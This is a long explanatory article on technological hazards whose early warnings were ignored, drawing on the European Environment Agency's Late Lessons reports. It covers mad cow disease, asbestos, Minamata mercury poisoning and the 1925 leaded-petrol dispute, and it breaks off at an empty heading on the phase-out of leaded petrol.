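# Ignored Early Warnings of Technological Hazards

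## What the Late Lessons reports are and how they classify missed warnings

An early warning is a credible, recorded sign or argument that a technology may cause harm, made before people generally accept that it does. Many harmful technologies drew such warnings years or decades before any government acted. The standard collection of cases is a pair of reports from the European Environment Agency (EEA), which the European Community set up in 1993 to supply its institutions and member states with environmental information. The first, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), begins with the first reports of radiation injuries in 1896. The second, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), adds older hazards that the first had left out and technologies whose dangers were still in dispute.

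David Gee, a former director of Friends of the Earth in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, started the project at the agency and sat on both editorial teams. Outside experts wrote most of the chapters. The editors chose fourteen cases for the 2001 volume, including overfishing, radiation, benzene, asbestos, sulphur dioxide, antibiotics in animal feed and "mad cow disease". They wanted hazards whose effects scientists by then understood well enough that the editors could fairly judge how governments had handled them. The 2013 volume has about twenty more cases, such as leaded petrol, DDT, honeybees, mobile phones and nanotechnology. An advisory board, the agency's scientific committee and the Collegium Ramazzini, an international academy of occupational and environmental health, advised on the choice.

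Each contributor in 2001 had to answer four questions: when the first credible scientific warning came; what regulators and others did or failed to do, and when; what the resulting costs were and who bore them; and what later decision-makers can learn. The 2013 contributors had seven questions. The question about costs proved the hardest, partly because few of the contributors were economists. The gap between warning and effective action was usually years or decades, and in some cases more than a century. *Time lags in environmental governance*, a later review, gives separate figures, compiled by the United Nations Environment Programme, for the interval from first scientific publication to global action: 13 years for the ozone layer and 55 to 58 years for mercury, DDT and the industrial chemicals known as PCBs.

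The European Environment Agency pointed out that many contributors had taken part in the disputes they described. Joe Farman, who wrote on the ozone layer, had discovered the hole in it. Peter Infante, who wrote on benzene, had done the first study to follow a group of exposed workers over time and had spent years trying to reduce their exposure. Two contributors worked for Greenpeace's research laboratories. The editors asked for conclusions that fitted "the spirit of the times" rather than hindsight, which is difficult for people whose own warnings proved right. Their chapters are strong on dates and documents but less reliable on how reasonable the other side looked at the time.

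### Precaution and the two ways of being wrong

The precautionary principle is the rule that lack of full scientific certainty is not by itself a reason to postpone action against serious or irreversible harm. German scientists and officials developed it in the 1970s, when forests were dying and air pollution was one suspected cause. In 1992 the Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on environment and development, extended it to the environment as a whole. The Rio text refers to cost-effective measures, and the German principle also required that the cost of prevention be proportionate to the likely benefit.

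The European Environment Agency used John Snow, a London physician, as an early example. In September 1854 Snow found that nearly all of 83 people who had died of cholera around Golden Square had drunk from the Broad Street pump. On his advice the authorities took off the pump handle the next day. The Royal College of Physicians had already rejected Snow's theory that dirty water carried cholera, and Robert Koch did not announce discovering the bacterium responsible until 1884. The outbreak was declining anyway, so removing the handle only hastened its end. The example shows that Snow could weigh beforehand the longer walk for water that some Londoners would face if he was wrong against the additional deaths if he was right and nobody acted.

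Statisticians call these two errors false positives, which here means reporting a rise that is really due to chance, and false negatives, which means missing a real rise. A researcher who wants to know whether a pollutant has increased starts from the null hypothesis that it has not. By convention, the researcher rejects that hypothesis only if chance alone would produce so large a rise less than one time in 20, or one in 100. This convention limits the rate of false positives but not of false negatives, which become more likely as samples get smaller and natural variation gets larger. A monitoring programme with a statistical power of 30% has a 30% chance of detecting a real rise of a given size. It will miss that rise 70% of the time, and an official can present each missed rise as evidence that the pollutant has not increased.

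A false negative is a real hazard that authorities treat as safe, so nobody acts in time. A false positive, or false alarm, is a harmless or minor risk that they regulate as if it were serious. All fourteen cases in the 2001 report are false negatives because they were chosen by how they turned out. Authorities also have to decide how strong the evidence must be before they act, which is a political choice.

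### The twelve lessons and their reception

The editors drew twelve lessons from the fourteen histories, which the European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* sets out at length. The lessons fit fairly well into four groups.

The largest group of lessons is about knowledge, and includes expecting to be ignorant of something, monitoring over the long term, looking for blind spots within and between disciplines, and checking assumptions against what people actually do. In the late 1960s Britain's Swann Committee foresaw many of the problems that antibiotics in livestock would cause, yet researchers did not follow up its concerns about resistance until the 1990s.

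Two lessons concern claims about benefits and alternatives, which regulators often accepted without checking. Doctors gave DES, a synthetic oestrogen, to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. Trial data from 1953 showed that it did not work in certain groups of women and caused harm, but the manufacturers kept marketing it. Bans came 20 to 30 years later, after researchers found a rare vaginal cancer in the daughters of treated women. Nobody had foreseen that cancer, but closer scrutiny of whether the drug worked might still have prevented some cases.

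Two more lessons are that regulators should draw on the knowledge and values of people outside the expert community, such as the Swedish farmers who knew how to raise animals without routine antibiotics and gave up routine use before the law required it. The last group of lessons is about institutions. Regulators should be independent of the interests they regulate, departments should talk to one another, and authorities should act on reasonable grounds for concern instead of always waiting for another study. In the Californian sardine fishery of the 1930s, scientists at the responsible agency who were critical lost their jobs.

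The editors admitted a tension between learning more and acting sooner. Research on the Great Lakes, for instance, kept raising new questions about why bird populations had crashed. The Swann Committee called for more research but said explicitly that its recommendations should not wait for the results.

In *More late lessons from early warnings*, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, welcomed the second volume of *Late Lessons* for its treatment of unquantifiable uncertainty and its case for involving the public. The council had already cited the first volume in its own work on emerging biotechnologies.

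Meynen (2013), in *Late lessons from early warnings*, a review from the environmental movement, called the second volume a must-read. But he argued that treating each hazard in its own chapter leaves out the economic system that produces them all, and that the conclusions are weaker than the facts warrant. He also noted that the 2001 volume had omitted climate change to keep controversy away from the rest of the book. By the 2013 volume's own criteria, there was sufficient evidence linking emissions to rising temperatures by 1990. His criticism of the omission is fair, since the book was about neglected warnings and climate change was one of the largest.

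Maynard reviewed the cases in *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in *Occupational and Environmental Medicine* in 2002, and agreed that regulators should plainly have paid more attention to some of them. Maynard thought others were less clear, and counted growth hormones, PCBs and benzene in petrol among the more controversial choices.

Researchers have continued to use the method since both volumes were published. *Boundaries, Limits, Global Threats* describes how Foss Hansen and colleagues applied it in 2024 to PFAS, a large family of persistent industrial chemicals. They found that the response was slow partly because authorities had long relied on voluntary measures by industry.

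### From kinds of ignorance to kinds of missed warning

The European Environment Agency separated three states of knowledge that people loosely call uncertainty. Under *risk*, all the possible outcomes are known and can be given probabilities. Under *uncertainty*, the outcomes are known but there is no adequate basis for giving them probabilities. Under *ignorance*, some of the outcomes are unknown, so no assessment can include them.

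The European Environment Agency attached dates to its examples because a hazard's classification changes as people learn more about it. The agency classed mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, as ignorance before 1959 and as risk from 1965, and antibiotics in animal feed as uncertainty since 1969. The editors thought regulators could at least limit the damage from hazards that are still unknown. Regulators can be wary of chemicals that persist in the environment or build up in living tissue, and they can avoid letting one technology dominate a use, so that any unexpected harm is smaller.

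*Late Lessons* also distinguishes between two kinds of ignorance. *Institutional ignorance* occurs when relevant information exists somewhere in society but the people making the decision do not have it, and better communication can cure it. *Societal ignorance*, in which nobody has the information, calls for research and enough flexibility to change course.

Neither term fits an official who had the warning and did nothing. The editors found many such officials. Domingo Jiménez Beltrán, then the agency's director, wrote in the preface to the European Environment Agency's first volume that a lack of political will seemed to matter even more in these histories than a lack of trusted information. With that group added, missed warnings fall into three classes:

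- Foreseen and set aside: the decision-makers had the warning and did not act on it, or acted too little.
- Institutional ignorance: the knowledge existed somewhere in society but did not reach the people deciding.
- Societal ignorance: nobody had thought of the hazard at the time.

A harm can be foreseen before it is proven. Officials who set a warning aside are usually in a state of uncertainty, meaning that they know what the harm might be but can't reliably estimate its probability. The class of a case depends on what a particular decision-maker knew at a particular date, so a single technology can fall into more than one class.

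### Mad cow disease in Britain

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, is a fatal brain disease that cattle caught from feed containing the rendered remains of other animals. People can contract a human form, variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease. *The Bovine Spongiform Encephalopathy (BSE) Epidemic in the United Kingdom* (Cleeland, 2018) put the toll at 170,000 infected cattle, 4.4 million more killed as a precaution, and 164 human deaths in Britain.

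*'Mad cow disease' 1980s–2000*, van Zwanenberg and Millstone's chapter in the 2001 volume, reconstructs the government's decisions largely from the records of a public inquiry. The government acknowledged the first cases in November 1986. The Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food was responsible, and it had to both promote the food industry and protect the public from unsafe food. Its senior officials saw from the start that the disease might pass to humans, though they thought the chance slight. Early in 1988, one of them told colleagues that there was no evidence of human infection but that they could not say there was no risk.

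In February 1988 officials advised the minister, John MacGregor, to have visibly sick cattle slaughtered and to compensate the farmers. Those animals were going into human food at the time. MacGregor refused, asking where the offsetting savings would come from and fearing for exports. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone estimated that compensation for the cases recorded up to mid-1988 would have cost about £1.5 million. By 1998 the government expected to spend £4.2 billion on the BSE crisis between 1996 and 2001. Slaughtering the visibly sick cattle would have kept them out of human food, but it would not have prevented the later spending, because many more cattle were already incubating the disease without symptoms.

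The health department knew nothing of this for most of the period. From December 1986, scientists at the ministry's veterinary laboratory were forbidden to discuss the disease with outsiders. The Chief Medical Officer, the government's senior doctor, heard of it only in March 1988, about 17 months after the agriculture ministry, because ministers wanted medical backing for leaving sick cattle in the food supply. The Chief Medical Officer insisted on an expert committee instead. At its first meeting, on 20 June 1988, the committee demanded that sick animals be removed from the food supply.

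So in the winter of 1987–88 the same disease fell into two classes. The agriculture ministry foresaw the danger to humans and set it aside. The health department was a case of institutional ignorance, because the agriculture ministry had kept the information to itself.

The European Environment Agency also listed BSE under societal ignorance, which is right for the years before 1986, when nobody knew of the disease. But in 1979 a Royal Commission, worried that animal waste in feed could spread infections, had recommended minimum standards for processing it. A new government dropped the planned rules, which it considered a needless burden on industry. It is unclear whether the rules would have slowed BSE.

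Meanwhile ministers kept reassuring the public that there was no evidence of danger, but for the most part nobody had looked for any. Research on whether cows pass the disease to their calves began only in 1989, and it eventually showed that they do. An experiment to see whether feed infected with scrapie, a related sheep disease, would give cattle BSE did not take place until 1996. No one surveyed how many infected but healthy-looking cattle were entering the food chain. Without such research, the lack of evidence was no reason to think beef was safe, since nobody would have found any evidence either way. In May 1990 the government's own advisers warned that it would not be justified to say categorically that there was no risk to humans. In June the agriculture minister told Parliament that there was "clear scientific evidence that British beef is perfectly safe".

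That assurance hindered cheap precautions. In February 1990 the inspectors' professional body proposed that slaughterhouses cut the meat from cattle heads before splitting the skull, so that brain tissue would not contaminate it. Civil servants persuaded ministers not to require this, because a new rule would add to public debate about BSE. In 1995 unannounced inspections found 48% of slaughterhouses breaking the rules on removing high-risk offal. A representative of the enforcement staff recalled that they had thought the rules were mostly for show, since the official message was that there was probably no problem. The policy collapsed in March 1996, when the government's advisers concluded that contaminated food was the most probable cause of the new human disease.

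The public inquiry under Lord Phillips, which reported in 2000, judged the government less harshly than van Zwanenberg and Millstone did. It criticised the campaign of reassurance and the delays, but held that the government had been anxious to protect human health and that the ministry had no policy of favouring farmers over consumers. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone could not reconcile those findings with the inquiry's own evidence. Sir Richard Southwood, who chaired the 1988 committee, came closer to their view. In *'Too secret...too late'*, he blamed the ministry's secrecy, its late start and its softness towards industry. The disagreement is mostly about motive, but well-meaning people can also set a warning aside, and MacGregor did turn down the advice his officials gave him in February 1988.

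## Asbestos and Minamata: warnings from inspectors, workers and fishing families

Senior officials and government scientists were the first to see that BSE might endanger people. The first to notice the harm from asbestos, and from mercury at Minamata in Japan, were factory inspectors without medical training, textile workers, local doctors and people who fished for a living. Governments took decades to act in both cases, and may have neglected the warnings because of who gave them.

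### Asbestos from 1898 to the bans

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that resists fire. Mining of white asbestos began at Thetford, Canada, in 1879, and within 20 years manufacturers had developed more than 100 products from it. Inhaling asbestos dust causes asbestosis (scarring of the lungs), lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen.

According to Gee and Greenberg's chapter *Asbestos* in the 2001 volume, the earliest account of the danger came from Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors. In 1898 Deane listed asbestos among four dusty trades under observation that year because doctors had already attributed lung injuries to the work. The government's medical inspector had examined the dust under a microscope and found sharp, glass-like particles. Women inspectors made similar observations in 1909 and 1910. These findings appeared in annual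 reports that circulated widely among politicians and officials, but nobody acted on them, even though nobody disputed them.

In 1899 Montague Murray, a doctor at Charing Cross Hospital in London, saw a 33-year-old asbestos worker with lung disease. The man said he was the only survivor of the ten people who had been working in the carding room when he started. Murray repeated this to a government inquiry into industrial diseases in 1906, adding that he had only the patient's word for it. He also told the inquiry that the disease was now less likely because factories took considerable trouble over dust. The inquiry left asbestos off its list of causes, and no one checked what had happened to the other nine workers.

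In the same year, a French factory inspector reported deaths among asbestos textile workers and described equipment for capturing the dust, but French officials largely ignored the report. Gee and Greenberg put the deaths at about 50, while Times Higher Education's *Hazards of unsettling the dust* (2001), a review of a later history of the industry, gives 16 in a factory's first five years.

After experiments on rats in 1911, Britain's Factory Department pressed for exhaust ventilation, but its inquiries in 1912 and 1917 found too little evidence to justify further action. By 1918 insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers. They could act on weaker evidence because wrongly refusing a customer cost them little, while wrongly accepting one could cost them a great deal. Their successors forgot this lesson, and asbestos claims did huge damage to American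 insurers in the 1990s.

Nellie Kershaw, who had worked with asbestos in Rochdale, died in 1924. Hers was the first death of an asbestos worker to lead to an inquest. Her doctor said he saw 10 to 12 such cases a year. A pathologist wrote up her case in a medical journal, other doctors published more, and the government finally ordered a study. The medical inspector E. R. A. Merewether and the factory inspector C. W. Price examined 363 workers and found asbestosis in about a quarter of them. The figure was 66% among those with 20 years or more in the trade. These numbers were probably too low, because the study covered only current employees and missed everyone who had left through illness.

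The results led in 1931 to the world's first rules on asbestos dust, along with medical checks and compensation. They applied only to parts of the manufacturing process and did not cover the people who installed or removed asbestos, who often breathed more dust. Inspectors brought two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968.

In *Too little, too late*, the historian Bartrip questioned the usual account of these years, in which the rules came long after people understood the hazard, and manufacturers, doctors and inspectors deserved blame. He thought that hindsight had dominated earlier histories. He has a point about the period before 1930, when nobody had measured how common the disease was and tuberculosis often confused the diagnosis. But Deane had asked for comparative death rates in 1898, and the European Environment Agency judged that monitoring workers' health was well within the abilities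 of the time. His objection is much weaker for the decades after 1931, when the government had its own figures and hardly enforced its own rules.

Evidence of cancer followed the same course. German authorities made asbestos lung cancer a compensable disease in 1943. In Britain, the manufacturer Turner Brothers asked the epidemiologist Richard Doll to study its Rochdale workers. Doll found that those exposed for 20 years or more had ten times the expected risk of lung cancer. He published the findings in 1955, although the company's directors tried to suppress them. The British government took another 30 years to compensate people with asbestos lung cancer, and then only those who also had asbestosis. In 1960 doctors in South Africa reported 47 cases of mesothelioma, all but two in people who had been exposed to asbestos. Some victims' only exposure was playing on waste dumps as children.

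Britain's new asbestos limits in 1969 still did not account for cancer. They were based on a single company study, and one of the men who carried it out later admitted to a writer in The Independent that it was inadequate for the purpose.

Gee and Greenberg called one cause of delay the "latency lacuna". Asbestos diseases take 10 to 40 years to appear, so by the time researchers can show what a given amount of dust does, factories have usually become cleaner, and manufacturers can say the evidence comes from conditions that no longer exist. Murray made this argument in 1906, and nobody could refute it without waiting several more decades.

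France banned asbestos in 1997. Britain and the European Union followed in 1998 and 1999, with a deadline of 2005 for all member states. Canada challenged the French ban at the World Trade Organization and lost, with the final ruling in 2001. The appeal judges held that a government may base a health measure on respected scientific opinion even when most scientists disagree. According to the anti-asbestos campaigner Kazan-Allen, in *The Precautionary Principle*, when Chile decided on a ban, Canada's prime minister telephoned Chile's president to ask that it not become law. The United States did not announce a ban on the remaining uses of asbestos until March 2024.

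British safety authorities estimated in the mid-1990s that asbestos cancers killed about 3,000 people a year in the country, and that the number was rising. A 1999 forecast for the European Union predicted 250,000 mesothelioma cases over the following 35 years. A Dutch study estimated that the Netherlands would have had 34,000 fewer victims, out of 52,600, if it had banned asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993.

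### Minamata

Minamata lies on Kyushu, far from Japan's centres of power, as the Association for Asian Studies' *Minamata as a Window on Modern Japan* points out. The chemical company Chisso employed about a fifth of the city's workers and paid half of the local taxes. From 1932 its factory used mercury as a catalyst to make acetaldehyde, which later became important for plastics. The process also produced methylmercury, a nerve poison, which flowed into the bay with the wastewater.

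The fullest short account is *Minamata disease*, a chapter in the European Environment Agency's 2013 volume. Masazumi Harada, who wrote it with two others, was not a neutral observer, because he had studied the patients since 1961 and had accompanied two of them to a United Nations conference in 1972.

The fishing cooperative first asked Chisso for compensation around 1925. Its members noticed that barnacles did not grow on boats near the factory's outfall and that fish could not live in the water from it. The factory replied that such observations were unscientific and had no data behind them. But the cooperative kept detailed records, which showed the catch falling from an average of 459 tonnes in 1950–53 to 96 tonnes in 1956. Kumamoto Prefecture sent an official to the factory in 1952 at the fishermen's request. He recommended analysing the discharge, but the prefecture never did, even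 though Chisso had told it in writing that the factory used mercury.

Around 1953 the local cats, which ate a lot of fish, began to stagger, convulse and run in circles. The next year a newspaper reported that mice were plaguing one fishing village because its cats had died. In April 1956 a doctor at the company's hospital examined a five-year-old girl who had trouble walking and speaking. He notified the public health centre on 1 May, which officials count as the date the disease was discovered. By the end of August the hospital's director, Hajime Hosokawa, had counted 30 cases and 11 deaths.

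Researchers at Kumamoto University concluded in November 1956 that the patients had eaten contaminated fish from the bay, and they suspected the factory's wastewater was the source. A health ministry team agreed about the fish in March 1957 and called for a full investigation of the factory. Under Japan's food safety law, the authorities could have banned sales of the fish without identifying the poison. Shizuoka Prefecture had used that law in 1950 against shellfish containing an unidentified poison. When Kumamoto Prefecture asked the ministry for its opinion, the ministry replied that the law could not apply because there was no clear evidence that *all* the fish in the area were poisonous, and families went on eating the fish.

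In 1958 Chisso moved its outfall from the bay to the Minamata River. Hosokawa objected that new patients near the river would prove the factory responsible, and such patients began to appear in 1959. He was feeding the factory's wastewater to cats, and on 7 October 1959 cat number 400 developed the disease after being fed acetaldehyde waste for 78 days. The company kept the result secret and stopped the experiments until the following year.

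The university researchers did not know about the cat. When they asked Chisso about its processes, the company mentioned only vinyl chloride production, so they were studying the wrong part of the factory. A small local paper, the *Minamata Times*, pointed to acetaldehyde in December 1959, probably because workers had talked. The university did not find methylmercury in the acetaldehyde sludge until 1962. Hosokawa resigned that year without publishing, and testified about the cat from his hospital bed in 1970.

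Chisso stopped making acetaldehyde in May 1968 because it no longer needed the process. By then a similar factory in Niigata had poisoned more than 1,500 people. In September 1968, twelve years after the university's first report, the government accepted that the two factories were responsible. From October 1959 at the latest, Chisso's managers had foreseen the harm and disregarded it. The university lacked information about acetaldehyde because the company withheld it.

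### The placenta and the fight for recognition

In 1961, doctors believed that the placenta protected a foetus from poisons. That year Harada met two brothers, aged nine and five, with identical symptoms. Their mother said the older boy had Minamata disease, but doctors had told her the younger had cerebral palsy because he had never eaten fish. She didn't believe them. She had eaten the fish while pregnant and thought the child had absorbed the mercury for her. Harada later wrote that he had regarded her idea as an amateur's fancy.

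Shoji Kitamura of Kumamoto University suggested in 1959 that the poison might reach children through the placenta or breast milk. The numbers supported the idea. In the three worst-affected areas, 13 of the 188 children born between 1955 and 1958 (6.9%) had severe symptoms resembling cerebral palsy, compared with 0.2% to 0.6% in Japan as a whole. Officials still told researchers that they had no proof. Mothers who asked for help with medical costs learned that they would have to wait until some of the children had died and been autopsied. After two autopsies, officials recognised 17 children in December 1962. Before about 1959 this was a case of societal ignorance, but after that officials had the warning and demanded autopsies as proof.

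Compensation depended on recognition. In 1959 Chisso paid "sympathy money", 300,000 yen for a death, on condition that patients gave up any further claim even if the factory later proved to be the cause. A court struck down that agreement in 1973. In 1971 the government decided to recognise people who had eaten contaminated fish and showed characteristic nerve symptoms, even if there were other possible causes. Applications soared, and in 1977 the government began to require a combination of symptoms. The Supreme Court ruled in 2004 that the national and prefectural governments were liable and that the criteria should be relaxed, but the national government kept them.

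By September 2011, 2,273 Minamata disease patients had been officially recognised, while several tens of thousands of people with typical symptoms had not. Many of them received lump sums under political settlements in which nobody admitted liability. *A Social History of Minamata Disease* (Takamine, 2022), a lecture by a former editor of the regional newspaper, still described the disease as an ongoing issue.

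### Whether low status caused the neglect

Some of the evidence points directly to status as a reason warnings were ignored. In 1932 a freelance investigator named Tage told Britain's Trades Union Congress about three asbestosis patients who also had cancer. The congress did not profit from asbestos, yet its medical adviser, Thomas Legge, formerly the government's chief medical inspector of factories, suggested getting rid of Tage with a small fee. In Japan, critics of the mercury theory argued that scientists from the centre were more trustworthy than those from "hick" universities like Kumamoto. When a paper mill damaged fisheries near Tokyo in 1958, the city government halted the mill's production.

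At Minamata, however, money explains more than status does. Shizuoka's evidence against its shellfish was no stronger than Kumamoto's against its fish, but Shizuoka had no company like Chisso. By 1959 Chisso was making 85% of Japan's octanol, a plastics ingredient the country had previously imported, and trade ministry officials urged colleagues every week never to stop the company. The health official who advised against using the food law had gone beyond the law to import vaccine during a polio outbreak. When a lawyer later asked why he had treated the two cases differently, he answered that Chisso had not been behind the polio. The Tokyo comparison is less useful because a paper mill probably mattered less to the economy than Chisso.

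Warnings from people of high standing, such as Doll, an eminent epidemiologist, and Hosokawa, who ran a hospital, were not taken much more seriously. Douglas McAlpine, a British neurologist, listed methylmercury as a possible cause of Minamata disease in *The Lancet* in 1958. The health ministry set aside the findings of its own team.

Thin evidence explains the silence that met Deane in 1898 better than money does, since there is no record of a campaign against her. Deane wrote that only reliable statistics of deaths or health would be convincing proof, and that she had neither the time nor the opportunity to collect them. Murray had only one man's account of nine deaths in one room, but that was reason enough to look for the nine people, and nobody did. Deane did have a way to report the danger, since the government printed her findings. So did the fishermen, whose reports led to an inspection.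 Among these early warners, only Hosokawa plainly lacked a safe way to report what he knew.

Experiments can keep the evidence the same and change only the named author. *Pandora's Box* describes one in which a group at the University of Innsbruck emailed 3,300 researchers asking them to review an economics paper. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate with 54,000 citations, had written it with Sabiou Inoua, his former doctoral student, who had 42. Some invitations named only Smith, some only Inoua and some neither. Of the researchers who saw Smith's name, 38.5% agreed to review, compared with 30.7% of those who saw no name and 28.5% of those who saw Inoua's. The group then randomly assigned the reviewers who had agreed without seeing a name to one of the three versions of the paper, so that Smith's fame could not affect who took part. These reviewers rated the version with Smith's name highest.

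In a larger experiment, *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* (Nielsen, Baker and colleagues, 2021), 4,147 scientists in six disciplines rated abstracts that varied in the prestige of the author's country and university. It found only weak evidence that either made a difference. *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review* notes that controlled experiments on this subject are few and sometimes reach incompatible conclusions. Personal fame may matter more than a university's name, so the sneer about "hick" universities was perhaps less damaging than it sounds. None of these experiments compared a scientist with a fisherman, and the reviewers, unlike a factory's owners, had no business to protect.

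Low status probably made Deane, Tage and the mother at Minamata easier to ignore, but it was probably not the main reason Chisso kept operating.

### When lay observers were wrong

Workers also drew false comfort from seeing healthy retirees. When Gee visited British asbestos plants in the 1980s as a union safety adviser, workers told him about retired colleagues who had spent 20 or 30 years in the factory and still came to the annual pensioners' party. They took this as proof that the risk was low, but the people whom asbestos had killed or disabled were not at the party. Deane had described the same mistake in 1898, warning that every unhealthy trade has some old workers who seem to thrive on it.

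Medical training did not stop Turner Brothers' company doctor from passing on reassurances about asbestos. After visiting the Canadian mines in 1952, the doctor reported being told that many workers over 70 were still active and vigorous.

Murray's patient and the pensioners' friends were both generalising from the people they knew. The patient turned out to be right about the danger and the friends wrong, but an official could have settled either claim only by tracing everyone who had once worked in the room. Lay reports are therefore a good reason to investigate, but they can't replace an investigation.

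### Cranor's proposals

In *Protecting early warners and late victims*, a chapter of the 2013 volume, the American philosopher Cranor proposed extending whistleblower protections to people who warn of threats to health or the environment. The law would protect public and private employees who reasonably believed their warnings, even if the warnings later proved mistaken. Employees would have a secure channel for reporting, and an independent office would prosecute employers who retaliated. An employee would need only fairly modest evidence to start a case. Governments that wanted more warnings could also pay informants a share of the fines. Cranor took most of these proposals from existing law. The United States, for example, pays people who expose securities fraud 10 to 30% of penalties above $1 million.

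In a panel in the chapter, Gee argued that scientists who give early warnings differ from whistleblowers because they are not necessarily exposing wrongdoing. He wanted professional associations to defend them against harassment, and listed past targets, including John Snow and several scientists who studied French honeybees. He also proposed a prize named after Henrik Ibsen, whose play *An Enemy of the People* is about a doctor whose town turns against him for reporting that its baths are polluted. Hosokawa had drawn comfort from the play. Gee accepted that some warnings would be false alarms and thought the resulting harm acceptable, though he did not estimate it.

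These measures would have helped Hosokawa, provided that the channel led outside both the company and the government. In November 1959 a health ministry official told the ministry's expert committee not to name the factory, and the ministry dissolved the committee once it had identified organic mercury as the poison. The measures would have done less for Deane, whom nobody silenced, or for the fishermen, who did not work for Chisso. Deane and the fishermen needed an authority with a duty to investigate what they reported.

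Cranor's other main proposal was compensation without proof of negligence, modelled on the insurance that pays workers for injuries on the job. Officials would draw up tables of likely harms and payments in advance and monitor people living near hazardous plants. Companies might also have to post a bond beforehand. This would help victims sooner and give firms a reason to prevent harm. Cranor conceded that such schemes work best when the cause of an injury is obvious, as with a severed finger, and much less well for diseases that appear decades later. The size of the payments also matters. Britain had compensated workers for asbestosis since the early 1930s, but Turner Brothers' payments, such as £1 a week for a widow, stayed largely unchanged for decades and gave the company little incentive to reduce the dust.

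## Leaded petrol: who had to prove what

At Minamata, health officials would not ban the sale of fish without clear evidence that all the fish were poisonous. By refusing, they settled both the *burden of proof* and the *level of proof*. The burden of proof falls on whoever must supply the evidence, either those who say a thing is harmful or those who say it is safe. The level of proof is how strong the evidence must be before anyone acts. American scientists and businessmen argued about both in 1925, when they had to decide whether petrol should contain lead.

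Physicians had known since Roman times that lead was poisonous, so the dispute over leaded petrol was about whether the small amounts in exhaust fumes could harm the public.

### The conference of 1925

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped engines from "knocking", premature ignition of the fuel that limited performance. Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. The next year General Motors, DuPont and Standard Oil created the Ethyl Corporation to make the additive, and kept the word "lead" out of its name and sales literature.

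In *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, a chapter of the 2013 *Late Lessons* volume, Needleman and Gee date the first warning to 1922, when the chemist William Mansfield Clark told the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. The Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, asked General Motors whether it had considered public health. Midgley replied that the company had considered it very seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken", and that the average street would probably have too little lead to detect.

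In October 1924 workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey began to hallucinate. Five died within days and 35 others had severe neurological symptoms. At least six more had died at two other plants. New York State banned leaded petrol. The day after the fifth death, the federal Bureau of Mines published animal experiments that appeared to clear the fuel. General Motors had paid for them, and Ethyl had the right to approve the drafts. Critics, including David Edsall, the dean of Harvard Medical School, said the bureau had used too few animals for too short a time.

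Ethyl suspended sales in May 1925, and Cumming called a conference in Washington, which lasted less than seven hours. Industry speakers blamed the deaths on careless workers and said conditions in the street were quite different. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public or the government noticed. Alice Hamilton, the country's foremost authority on lead, said that one could control conditions in a factory but not in a whole country. Haven Emerson of Columbia University pointed out that counting deaths would miss people whose minds the lead had damaged.

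Some public health officials defended leaded petrol. Emery Hayhurst of the Ohio health department argued that 27 months of sales should have produced some poisonings if the fuel were dangerous. He was a paid consultant to Ethyl. A week earlier, he had privately agreed with a colleague who wanted to keep lead away from the public, though he feared that progress could not continue under such restrictions. His public argument was weak because lead builds up slowly in the body and nobody had been looking for mild poisoning.

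Robert Kehoe, a physician who advised Ethyl, then offered on the company's behalf to stop distribution "from that moment" if anyone could show an actual danger to the public, but he said nobody should discard so valuable a material on the basis of opinion. De M. Touart, a New York doctor who had treated some of the workers, proposed keeping the fuel off the market until someone had conclusively shown that it was not poisonous. Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, reproduces both statements. Kehoe and Touart asked for roughly the same level of proof but disagreed about who should supply it. Nobody had the long-term data on the public needed to meet that standard, so whichever side had to supply the proof would lose, and the conference left that burden with the critics.

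The conference also failed to compare lead with the alternatives. Cumming had meant to spend two or three days on them, but speakers hardly mentioned them. Midgley had driven a car on a 30% alcohol blend to an engineers' meeting in 1921 and praised the fuel. By April 1925 he and his superior, Charles Kettering, were saying that no other known material would do the job. A Commerce Department report, which officials did not release, showed that two dozen other industrial countries routinely used other anti-knock additives, mostly alcohol.

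Midgley thought alcohol made from farm waste would cost two dollars a gallon, which was a real objection, but engines needed only a blend. In government tests in 1933, petrol with 20% alcohol performed almost exactly as well as leaded petrol. Later in the decade, 2,000 service stations sold an alcohol blend called Agrol at the same price as leaded petrol, although it cost dealers an extra penny to handle. Giving up lead would therefore probably have cost only the difference between two workable fuels, which was far less than the industry implied.

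### Forty years of industry research

A committee of seven experts spent seven months studying 252 garage attendants, drivers and factory workers. In January 1926 it reported "no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded petrol, provided proper regulations controlled its use. It also warned that wider and longer use might cause chronic disease, and said the investigation must continue. The Public Health Service declined to pay for further study and accepted Kehoe's advice that industry should do so instead. Sales resumed that year.

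For the next 40 years, according to Needleman and Gee, Ethyl and General Motors funded and conducted all the studies of the additive. Kehoe directed the main laboratory, which the industry had built for him in Cincinnati. In his early work, he compared men who handled tetraethyl lead with others at the same plant. Both groups excreted lead, so he concluded that it was naturally present and could not be very harmful. Critics objected that the second group had breathed the fumes too. Kehoe then tested farmers in a remote village outside Mexico City, found lead in their food, utensils and excreta, and took this as confirmation.

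Kehoe's reasoning was flawed because it assumed that a common level of lead was natural and that a natural level was harmless. His comparison groups also hid the effect he was supposed to detect, because if everyone in a study has absorbed lead, those who have absorbed more will not look much sicker than the rest.

Nriagu thinks the industry paid for research mainly to generate uncertainty, as tobacco companies did. *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005) similarly describes companies financing scientists willing to support them. Kehoe may still have believed his own results. Under his rule, though, the companies that paid for nearly all the research would lose their product if the results showed harm. A British committee that examined leaded petrol in 1930 took advice from Kehoe and Cumming and saw no risk, even to police officers directing traffic.

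### Patterson, Needleman and the phase-out

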